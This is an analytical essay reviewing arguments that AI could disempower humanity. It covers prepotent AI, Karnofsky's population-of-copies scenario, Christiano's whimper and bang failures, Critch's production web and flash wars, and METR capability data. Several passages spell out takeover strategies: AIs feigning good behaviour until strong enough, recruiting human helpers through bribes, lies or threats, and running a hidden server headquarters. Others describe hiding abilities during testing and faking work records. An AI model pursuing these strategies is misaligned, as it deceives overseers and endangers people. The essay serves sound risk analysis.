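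The word "arbitrary" matters because developers do not choose an AI at random from all possible ones, and they would also be harmed if it made the air unbreathable. As in Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows, most possible designs may be deadly, but that is weak evidence about the designs people will choose. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the risk depends on which prepotent systems people would in fact build, and so on how hard people work at safety, and they leave the size of the risk open. They cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that complex and tightly coupled systems will fail catastrophically sooner or later. They contrast it with studies of highly reliable organisations, some of which have run hazardous operations for decades without incident.

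The argument does not depend on the AI's motives, because pollution from an automated industry could kill people even if no AI intended harm. But it applies only after humanity has lost the ability to intervene, so it cannot help show that a system of modest ability would ever bring about that loss.

Critch went further in the interview and said people should never build prepotent AI, even with good intentions. He knows many people who want a powerful machine to take charge of the Earth and protect humanity from itself, which he thinks is logical but very dangerous. People can correct mistakes gradually while they still control their environment, as they may yet do with the climate, but they could not correct a mistake in an unstoppable system.

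### Five kinds of error

Nobody wants to cause human extinction, or almost nobody, so Critch and Krueger ask how people might come to deploy a misaligned prepotent AI. They sort the possibilities with a series of yes-or-no questions about the developers:

1. Several groups each contribute something to the AI and no single team is responsible for the result. Carbon emissions build up in a similar way, as each country follows its own economic interest.
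2. One team builds the AI but does not realise that it is prepotent or will become so. The team's safety work then starts from false assumptions.
3. The team knows that the AI is prepotent and wrongly believes that humanity can survive it.
4. The team understands the danger, but the AI gets out against its wishes, through an accident, a theft or the AI's own efforts.
5. The team releases the AI knowingly. Its members may not care about human survival, may hope to threaten an enemy, or may have fallen for a confused moral argument, perhaps one that an AI produced.

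Most of these are familiar human failings, and none requires a highly intelligent AI. The failure to recognise prepotence is the closest to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in that an AI might deliberately hide its abilities to pass testing, but it can also happen with a less capable AI. Critch and Krueger point out that selection could have the same effect even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. If developers reject every system that displays a dangerous ability, they will tend to keep systems whose dangerous abilities do not show.

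They also describe social conditions that make the errors more likely: races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, the weakening of human minds and bodies through dependence on machines, and poor public discussion of the risk. Economic displacement is the report's best candidate for how AI could become prepotent without any single system being brilliant. If automated companies could supply one another with everything they needed, people would have no bargaining power over them, an idea that Critch later developed as the "production web".

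### Is prepotence really a weaker requirement?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Critch worked, announced the report in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020). The notice described prepotence as "a property weaker than superintelligence" that was more likely to come first.

In one sense this must be true. If every superintelligence would be prepotent, as Bostrom's arguments suggest, the first prepotent AI cannot arrive later than the first superintelligence. But the two could be the same machine. Prepotent AI is a separate danger only if some AI becomes unstoppable well before any AI becomes superintelligent, which does not follow from this argument.

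Whether a modest system could become prepotent depends on how much ability an AI needs to become unstoppable. The definition does not specify this, because it defines "unstoppable" by the outcome. Similarly, a doctor can know what "lethal dose" means without knowing how many grams of a particular drug will kill. None of the three capabilities provides a clear case of a modest system that could become unstoppable. The possibility that humanity grows weaker gives more support to the idea that one could. After a devastating war, or generations of dependence on machines, people might be unable to stop an AI that they could easily stop today.

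In fairness, Critch and Krueger never promised such a demonstration. They built the concept to cover many kinds of technology, including kinds nobody had yet thought of. They repeatedly say that their scenarios are possibilities, not forecasts, and that they are not trying to prove that an existential catastrophe is likely. Critch wanted the document to be usable both by readers who put the risk at 1% and by readers who put it at 30%. This is sensible for a research agenda, since someone can study how to keep an AI system stoppable without first deciding how clever it will be. The CHAI notice was less cautious and called the existential threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable". Anyone who cites the report as proof that superhuman ability is unnecessary is relying mostly on its definition of prepotence.

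### Sorting risks by who is accountable

Critch and Krueger expect any powerful AI to multiply soon after it appears, a prediction they call the *multiplicity thesis*. Its owners would sell copies, rivals would imitate it, and outsiders would demand some control over it. Building an AI that safely serves one user would then solve only part of the problem, because many systems working for many people can do harm that none of them chose.

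Critch took up the question of responsibility with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of "societal-scale" risks, classifies harms by who created the AI and what they expected or intended. The classification does not depend on the AI's level of ability. Apart from the stock market crash, the examples of the first four types are invented.

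| Type of risk | The AI's creators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable | Trading programs from many firms cause a stock market crash |
| Bigger than expected | They expected no major effect on society | An advice chatbot prompts groups of friends to quit work or college |
| Worse than expected | They expected a major effect and no substantial risk | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust each other |
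| Wilful indifference | They foresaw harm but did not intend it | A company ignores signs that its profitable software harms users |
| Criminal weaponization | They intended harm and did not act for a state | Terrorists build an AI for an attack |
| State weaponization | They intended harm and acted for a state | A government uses AI in a civil war |

Much of this carries over from the 2020 report. An AI that nobody recognised as prepotent is an extreme case of a technology with a bigger effect than its creators expected. But the threshold here is far lower, because the harm only has to affect a whole society.

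The stock market example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which interacting trading programs wiped more than a trillion dollars off US share values within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage. To cause the crash, the programs needed speed and large numbers but very little intelligence.

The advice chatbot is dangerous for a similar reason. It often tells people to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress, and in a six-month trial its users are happy with it. However, the trial did not recruit whole groups of friends. Once the chatbot is popular, friends who all receive the same advice take it more seriously, and many leave their jobs or courses together. Critch and Russell conclude that an AI should behave differently depending on how many copies of it are running. One bot can persuade one person to have lunch in Central Park without causing a problem, but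 a million copies doing the same would overcrowd the park. The number of copies causes the harm here, instead of the superhuman ability assumed in the classical case. The harm is also much smaller, since unemployment and suspicious emails are far less serious than extinction. Among the stories about unintended harm, only the production web threatens everyone's survival.

Critch and Russell designed their questions so that every possible case would fall under one of the six types. They admit that this is easy to achieve. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, but it would be useless. A good taxonomy has to reveal new risks or suggest ways to prevent them. Theirs does well with harms for which no single party is responsible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had missed these in an earlier scheme because he assumed that an AI's creators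 share one intention. Their taxonomy does less well with misuse, because the questions concern the people who create the AI. If terrorists misuse a model from a well-meaning company, the harm counts as the company's failure to expect or prevent it, not as weaponization.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that compiles earlier classifications of AI risk, includes the taxonomy among its source documents. The concept of prepotence seems to have been used less. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply it or test a real system against it, though a passing use could easily go unnoticed.

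Loss of control, a related idea, has received more recent attention. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that existing work mostly concerns hypothetical systems that could defeat human oversight completely, which is close to what Critch and Krueger meant by "unstoppable". The paper instead considers whose control is at stake and at what level. Societies lose control of parts of themselves all the time, and they can recover if other parts absorb the failure and rebuild. The paper therefore recommends strengthening people's control over the systems they need for survival and happiness. Prepotence, by contrast, has no degrees, so the concept is of little use for analysing AI that people could stop, but only slowly and with great sacrifice. A dangerous AI of ordinary ability would most likely fit that description.

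## Could many human-level AIs overpower humanity?

An AI no more capable than a person could still be dangerous if enough copies of it were running. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do from a computer. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

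Karnofsky took the classical argument about superintelligence seriously, but he didn't think the danger depended on superintelligence. He imagined a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thought we should worry about them, and therefore about a similar population of AIs. He left the question of why AIs would want to attack for later posts.

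### How large would the population be?

Creating an AI takes far more computation than running it. Developers train a model once, on an enormous amount of data, and can then run it cheaply as often as they like. Whoever trained the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computing power to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = training computation ÷ (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

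Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could run roughly 320 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, which might bring their number into the billions.

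Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. His figure for the computing power needed to run each AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which makes the population larger, but his training figure is towards the low end of what the report suggests human-level AI might need, which makes it smaller. Karnofsky says Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger population, but later than 2036, the date he had in mind.

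The inputs for current models are very different. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models may have taken more. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that running OpenAI's GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word).

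The remaining input is how many tokens equal a person's work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers two answers. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which is several times more. Putting each answer into Karnofsky's formula gives these results:

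| Assumptions | Training (operations) | Running one copy (operations per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Recent models, at the speed of human thought | 10²⁶ | 0.8 to 5 × 10¹² | 600,000 to 4 million |
| Recent models, at the speed of human software work | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 20,000 to 1.1 million |

The new figures are rough because they combine one company's training costs with another's running costs. They are still at least 80 times smaller than Karnofsky's, mainly because the training run is 10,000 times smaller.

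However, Karnofsky's formula now misses most of the hardware, because it counts only the computers used for training, and AI companies have since built huge fleets of machines to serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI could use about 10²⁵ operations a day to run models, which would match a 10²⁶ training run in ten days. Epoch AI combines this figure with usage statistics to estimate that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post on 01.me, gives 6.8 million for the whole world. The two estimates conflict, because they are nearly equal even though OpenAI owns only part of the world's computers.

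Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's 7 million workers multiplied 4.6-fold each year, they would pass Karnofsky's 320 million in about two and a half years. The number could already be much higher with cheap models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future.

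So Karnofsky's number looks attainable, but these estimates count workers only for tasks that AI can already do. If a model can't do a job, running 7 million copies of it may not help.

### From a large population to a takeover

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and are willing to cooperate. In his scenario, most of them behave well at first so that people will run more of them and let them control company decisions, robots and perhaps military drones. A few get caught stealing or lying, but the world doesn't give up a profitable technology over scattered incidents. He compares the AIs to a discontented population that avoids hopeless uprisings and waits until it has a real chance of winning.

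The AIs could communicate by email. Their main weakness is that people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. They therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a site where they can run servers that nobody can switch off. Human helpers could rent one. The AIs might recruit these helpers with money, lies, threats or a sincere promise of good treatment later. Since the site would officially belong to a person, the authorities might never look into it. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's own servers and fake the evidence that they were doing their jobs.

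The population of AIs could operate from its headquarters, making money on the financial markets, buying more computers, developing weapons and building robots. Once it was well armed, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. When it was ready to attack, AIs elsewhere would join in, including those that people were relying on for help.

Keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers, one escaped AI could break into some of the others, or pay someone to rent them, and run more copies of itself on them with little competition. Karnofsky describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

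Some of these steps no longer seem far-fetched. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI also reports that AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during another organisation's safety test in October 2026, though they got no private data. The later steps, such as arming a secret headquarters, are still guesswork.

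The AIs would also need a physical economy. If they killed everyone, nobody would be left to run power stations, drive lorries or make spare parts, and existing robots can't take over that work. The AIs could get by for years on existing chips and salvaged machinery, so they would not have to replace the whole economy, but they would probably need thousands of robots about as versatile as people. Until such robots exist, even hostile AIs have a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

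### How capable must each AI be?

Karnofsky's AIs are not mediocre. He gives them skills comparable to those of unusually well-paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets the requirement in a different way. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was also at Open Philanthropy, focuses on "APS" systems, which have three properties:

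- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

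AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but is not strategically aware, because it has no model of anything beyond the board. A strategically aware system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith requires it to do this only about as well as a human can.

Carlsmith includes planning and awareness in the definition because he thinks they make the harm hard to contain. An AI that seeks power would resist people's efforts to contain it, unlike radioactive contamination, which spreads and is difficult to clean up but does not resist.

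This requirement is far below superintelligence, because an APS system only has to beat humans at some tasks and may be poor at the rest. It can consist of many smaller systems that need not plan individually, and it doesn't have to be able to improve itself. No single system has to dominate the world either, because Carlsmith considers the total power that misaligned systems might gain.

But being better than the best humans at research or military strategy is still a narrow superhuman ability. Carlsmith says he deliberately set the bar low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He would favour a much higher threshold, at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. His definition therefore identifies the systems worth worrying about, but it doesn't show that the weakest of them could disempower humanity.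 In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

### Would the copies act together?

Critics have focused on Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs cooperate. Even AIs that all wanted to rebel would have to trust each other, and almost anything that helps them build that trust also helps the people watching them. If AIs plot by email, their overseers can read the messages, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. If AIs can verify each other's intentions by inspecting each other's code, a company can use the same method on its own AIs. Companies would also have AIs to help with this oversight.

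Karnofsky replies that he was asking only whether AIs would win if they attacked together, and that he hopes for good methods of oversight but doesn't take them for granted. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in civil wars people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them. This is a reasonable defence of a limited claim, but the claim can't establish a risk of takeover by itself, because it doesn't cover how likely the AIs are to share a hostile goal.

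How likely AIs are to act together against humanity depends partly on how similar they are. Copies of one model would have the same goals, or at least the same training, and each could predict fairly well what the others would do. Having many developers might not add much variety. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of a well-known AI takeover scenario, argues that even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Karnofsky likewise doubts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would create a safe balance of power. He argues that if the AIs all prefer each other's goals to ours, only their total strength matters. If the AIs instead stayed loyal to different owners, the situation would be closer to a world of competing firms and states.

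However, the similarity that makes it easier for copies to conspire also makes their conspiracy fragile. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and developers who catch one copy plotting know what to look for in the rest. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes (common-cause failure), so they would be worse at correcting each other than the same number of people. For example, they might all be convinced by a foolish plan that officers in a human army would question.

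Another objection is that computing power is scarce and its owners guard it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. AIs that rebelled with only a small stolen share of this would be far outnumbered by the AIs still under human control, as long as those did not join them. Karnofsky replies that the rebelling AIs could hide on machines that people believe are doing legitimate work. Hardware limits are also weakening, because each chip can run more agents than before and new capacity doubles every nine months. For now, scarcity does protect against a small escaped population, but it offers much less protection against AIs that already run most of the machines.

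A further objection is that even if each AI is only human-level, the argument still assumes that the group has superhuman ability. Three hundred million expert workers who never sleep and share one purpose would outmatch any company or army in history. In Bostrom's terms, they would be a collective superintelligence, and also a speed superintelligence if they thought faster than people.

Someone who doubts that any mind could be vastly cleverer than the best scientists can reject the classical case on that ground, but not Karnofsky's. His argument relies on a large population of human-level AIs, whose size outsiders can estimate from computing budgets. However, he must also assume that the AIs would act together, which the classical case does not require, because a population is superhuman only to the extent that its members do so.

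### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The most widely quoted measure of whether AIs can do long pieces of work comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI spends. The researchers timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

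In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and are getting harder to measure. It adds tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon had been doubling about every four months and that growth on checkable tasks is still exponential.

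The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

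METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check, and developers can train models directly on such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

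In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Karnofsky's main assumption is that AIs can do everything a remote worker can. Current systems do not yet meet it, although they exceed a remote worker's ability on many programming tasks.

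There is less evidence on how well large numbers of AIs work together. One informative case is AI research, where a company can put many agents to work towards a common goal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

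The finding suggests that AI labour can add up to a substantial contribution inside an organisation that people run, but it does not test whether AIs could organise themselves in secret. It also bears on how long AI would stay at a human level. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that extra AI labour has so far sped up research without running into a shortage of computing power, but thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later. If it doesn't, the AIs in Karnofsky's population might soon be individually superhuman, and his argument would mostly describe a short stage before the classical case.

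### Why a long task is not a long strategy

A 50% success rate is useful when failures do little harm. A programmer can run the model again or discard code that doesn't work. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) records GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap may be wider in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

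A takeover would be a long series of such tasks. If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the whole plan works about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it works about one time in nine, and at 99% about nine times in ten.

A large population of AIs might make up for a low success rate by trying each step many times. Ten independent attempts at a task that succeeds half the time will almost certainly include at least one success. But the AIs would have to recognise which attempt had succeeded, and copies of one model may all fail for the same reason. Many steps in a takeover also allow only one attempt, because a failed bribe or a clumsy break-in would alert people and lead them to look for the rest of the plot.

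METR's researchers call a task "messy" if it has features that make it harder, such as irreversible mistakes, attempts that use up limited resources, or success that is difficult to measure. According to emptysqua.re, messiness hinders AIs more than humans. Secretly building up power against human opposition would be messy in all these ways, and the opponents would change their behaviour in response. Even a time horizon of several months on software tasks would therefore not show that an AI could carry out such a plan.

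## Could competition between AI systems be enough?

A takeover by millions of human-level AIs would require them to share a goal and pursue it together. In arguments about competition, the AIs may serve different owners and have different goals, and humanity loses control because of what the competition rewards.

Paul Christiano gave an influential version of this argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He thought the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers, was probably wrong. He described two other ways to fail, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

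### A whimper or a bang

The "whimper" scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. A police force could use machine learning to reduce reported crimes, and might eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

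For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the economy grew more complex, they would need machines to do this for them, and those machines would also work towards something easy to measure. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

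In Christiano's "bang" scenario, AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training tries out a huge number of ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, though he found it very plausible that it would by default. He also hoped that, because training changes a system gradually, it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to behave well.

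If influence-seeking systems spread, they would make themselves useful until society depended on them too heavily to recover from their failure. A war or serious cyberattack might then break a few automated systems, which would push others into conditions they had not met in training. The influence-seekers would stop cooperating at that point, because they would have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure".

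This second scenario is a treacherous turn spread across many systems. It involves no single leading AI, but the AIs must still be able to outwit whoever is trying to detect them. The first scenario requires no such deception at the start, only a society that hands more and more decisions to machines that pursue the wrong goals.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, who had proposed the idea of prepotent AI the year before, tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. All of them involve a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

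Critch gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one friend gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, and it hardly matters who they are. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI, so shutting down or correcting one system or company might achieve little while the pressures on all of them stay the same.

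His main story is the "production web":

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and rival companies turn it into "management assistants". These study a firm's cash flow and messages, recommend more profitable decisions, and are soon managing the staff directly.
2. Firms that automate their management make deals faster. The rest have to follow or lose business.
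3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they no longer need anything from companies outside the web.
4. One firm adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payments.
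5. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
6. People finally realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
7. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

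Critch then gives two more versions of the story. In the second, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax their own rules or go into decline. Governments then find that they could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

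In all three versions, the competition to produce works as a control loop, like a thermostat that brings a room back to the same temperature after someone opens a window. Critch warns against treating this process as an agent with wishes of its own. He also says such processes can be good, citing a proposed market in which private regulators would compete to find the best ways of making AI safe.

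The variations make it plausible that automation would spread no matter which jobs it reached first. They give less support to the last two steps, which are the dangerous ones. Critch gave every version the same ending, so the shared ending is not evidence that this outcome is hard to avoid.

### How fast could automated firms take over?

A small calculation shows how competition could have this effect without any sudden jump in AI ability. Suppose automated firms start with 1% of the world's output, which makes them 1/99 the size of all other firms together. If that ratio multiplies by *g* each year, it is *g*ᵗ/99 after *t* years. The automated firms produce half of everything when the ratio reaches 1:

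*t* = ln(99) / ln(*g*)

| Yearly gain on other firms (*g*) | Share of output after 10 years | Years until half of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.6% | 94 |
| 1.2 | 5.9% | 25 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 11 |

Going from half to 99% takes as long as reaching half did. At *g* = 1.5, the share is 7% after five years but 82% after fifteen, so the change might look minor until shortly before it became very hard to reverse.

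The model keeps *g* constant, although other firms can copy a successful method and self-improving software might raise *g*. It also leaves out taxes, laws, and shortages of electricity and robots. Most importantly, it leaves out who owns the automated firms and what they do with their profits. People might live very well on the dividends of an economy that was 99% automated.

### Why would the firms harm their owners?

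Christiano pressed this last point in an online exchange with Critch. He asked why software that runs a company and serves its shareholders would go on expanding production until the shareholders died. He argued that a company whose AI was faithful to its owners could automate everything, join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently, then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. If food and oxygen became scarce, it would put as much effort into securing them as other firms put into building factories. And if competition were driving every company towards disaster, a faithful automated chief executive would surely explain this to the board.

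Critch replied that faithfulness comes in degrees. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that it is still doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none can do so alone without falling behind, and they fail to reach an agreement. The AI follows the board's instructions at each step, yet the company drifts away from what the board members value.

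To show why small imperfections matter, Critch pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost nothing. The comparison fits a company only if errors build up and nobody corrects them. Christiano thought that an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while leading them to their deaths is misaligned, and is a central example of what alignment research is trying to prevent. On this view, the story gives no reason to think that faithful AI would be insufficient.

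The disagreement is therefore partly about a word and partly about the factual question of how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thought it would cost very little. He imagined that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. By his estimate, that owner's share of the world would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the loss is nearer a third.) In the calculation above, if the economy grew by 30% a year, owners who reinvested 99% would gain on those who reinvested 95% at a rate of only *g* = 1.01. At that rate, they would need more than 400 years to go from 1% of the economy to half. Automating a firm may bring a large advantage, but ceasing to care about people adds very little to it.

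Critch suspected that the advantage would be larger. He argued that organisations devoted purely to growth share simple values, so they might cooperate more easily than organisations with complicated human values. Christiano asked for an example, and questioned why Chinese and American makers of the same product would help each other when a firm that gave away its methods would lose to one that sold them. Critch did not give a convincing case, and said he would try to clear up the confusion in a later post.

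The researcher Carl Shulman added that a few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, and that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. He argued that if honest AI advisers warned them, these governments would have the motive and the means to stop the process. Critch was less sure. He estimated a chance of at least 10% that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and a chance of at most about 3% that a single power or system would take over the world.

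Christiano has the stronger argument about companies. Critch's scenario requires either AI that is much less faithful than its owners believe or a collective failure so complete that it continues even when death is imminent. But Critch never claimed that faithful AI was useless. He advised additional researchers to work on helping companies and countries reach agreements, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their products do what customers want.

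### Flash wars and powder kegs

Failures to reach agreement are easier to imagine between armies. In Critch's "flash war", two countries each build an AI system that watches the other's weapons for signs of an attack. Both promise all-out retaliation to deter an attack. In one version software launches the response, and in the other human officers do, under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. More reliable detectors would help, but Critch considers the practice of answering threats with threats an equally essential cause. This is a structural risk, in the vocabulary Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced.

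Both versions have precedents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack disabled the country's leaders. During the Iraq War in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system and decided to trust it. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, even when the countries started on neutral terms and peaceful options were available.

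Shulman found the flash war implausible for a different reason. An AI good enough for a government to trust with nuclear weapons should also be good enough to foresee this danger and report it. Another participant answered that leaders might see a system excel in many fields and wrongly assume it was equally good at managing a crisis. If so, the danger would come from giving too much power to an AI with too little ability.

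Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, thinks several of these pressures would act at once. His 2025 essay *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes how he would expect a catastrophe to happen, though he says he does not expect the future overall to go this way. In his scenario, at least three AI developers are within six months of one another. Their systems are obedient enough to be extremely useful, and small accidents and attempts at deception are so common that nobody stops using the systems because of them. Governments know that the stakes are enormous but have no plan. War, misuse, a seizure of power by a company or a country, and rebellion by the AIs then all become serious possibilities at about the same time. Everyone involved behaves understandably and blames someone else, and eventually one of these dangers leads to catastrophe.

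Hobbhahn's scenario belongs here because it has no single cause, but it still assumes superhuman ability. He expects billions of AIs with superhuman general abilities by 2030. In his scenario, everything becomes dangerous at once because AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within six months to three years. Nobody slows down because they are competing, and the result is irreversible because AI ability grows so quickly.

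### What ability does the story need?

No single machine in the production web has to be exceptionally intelligent. A management assistant that negotiates as well as a good executive but a hundred times faster would be enough to start the process. But the web as a whole has to be superhuman, because it must run mines, power stations and factories with no human labour, improve its own software, keep ahead of regulators, and defend its buildings against governments. This is far beyond what any company can do today, and current AI systems still fall short of the standard an employer would expect in ordinary office tasks.

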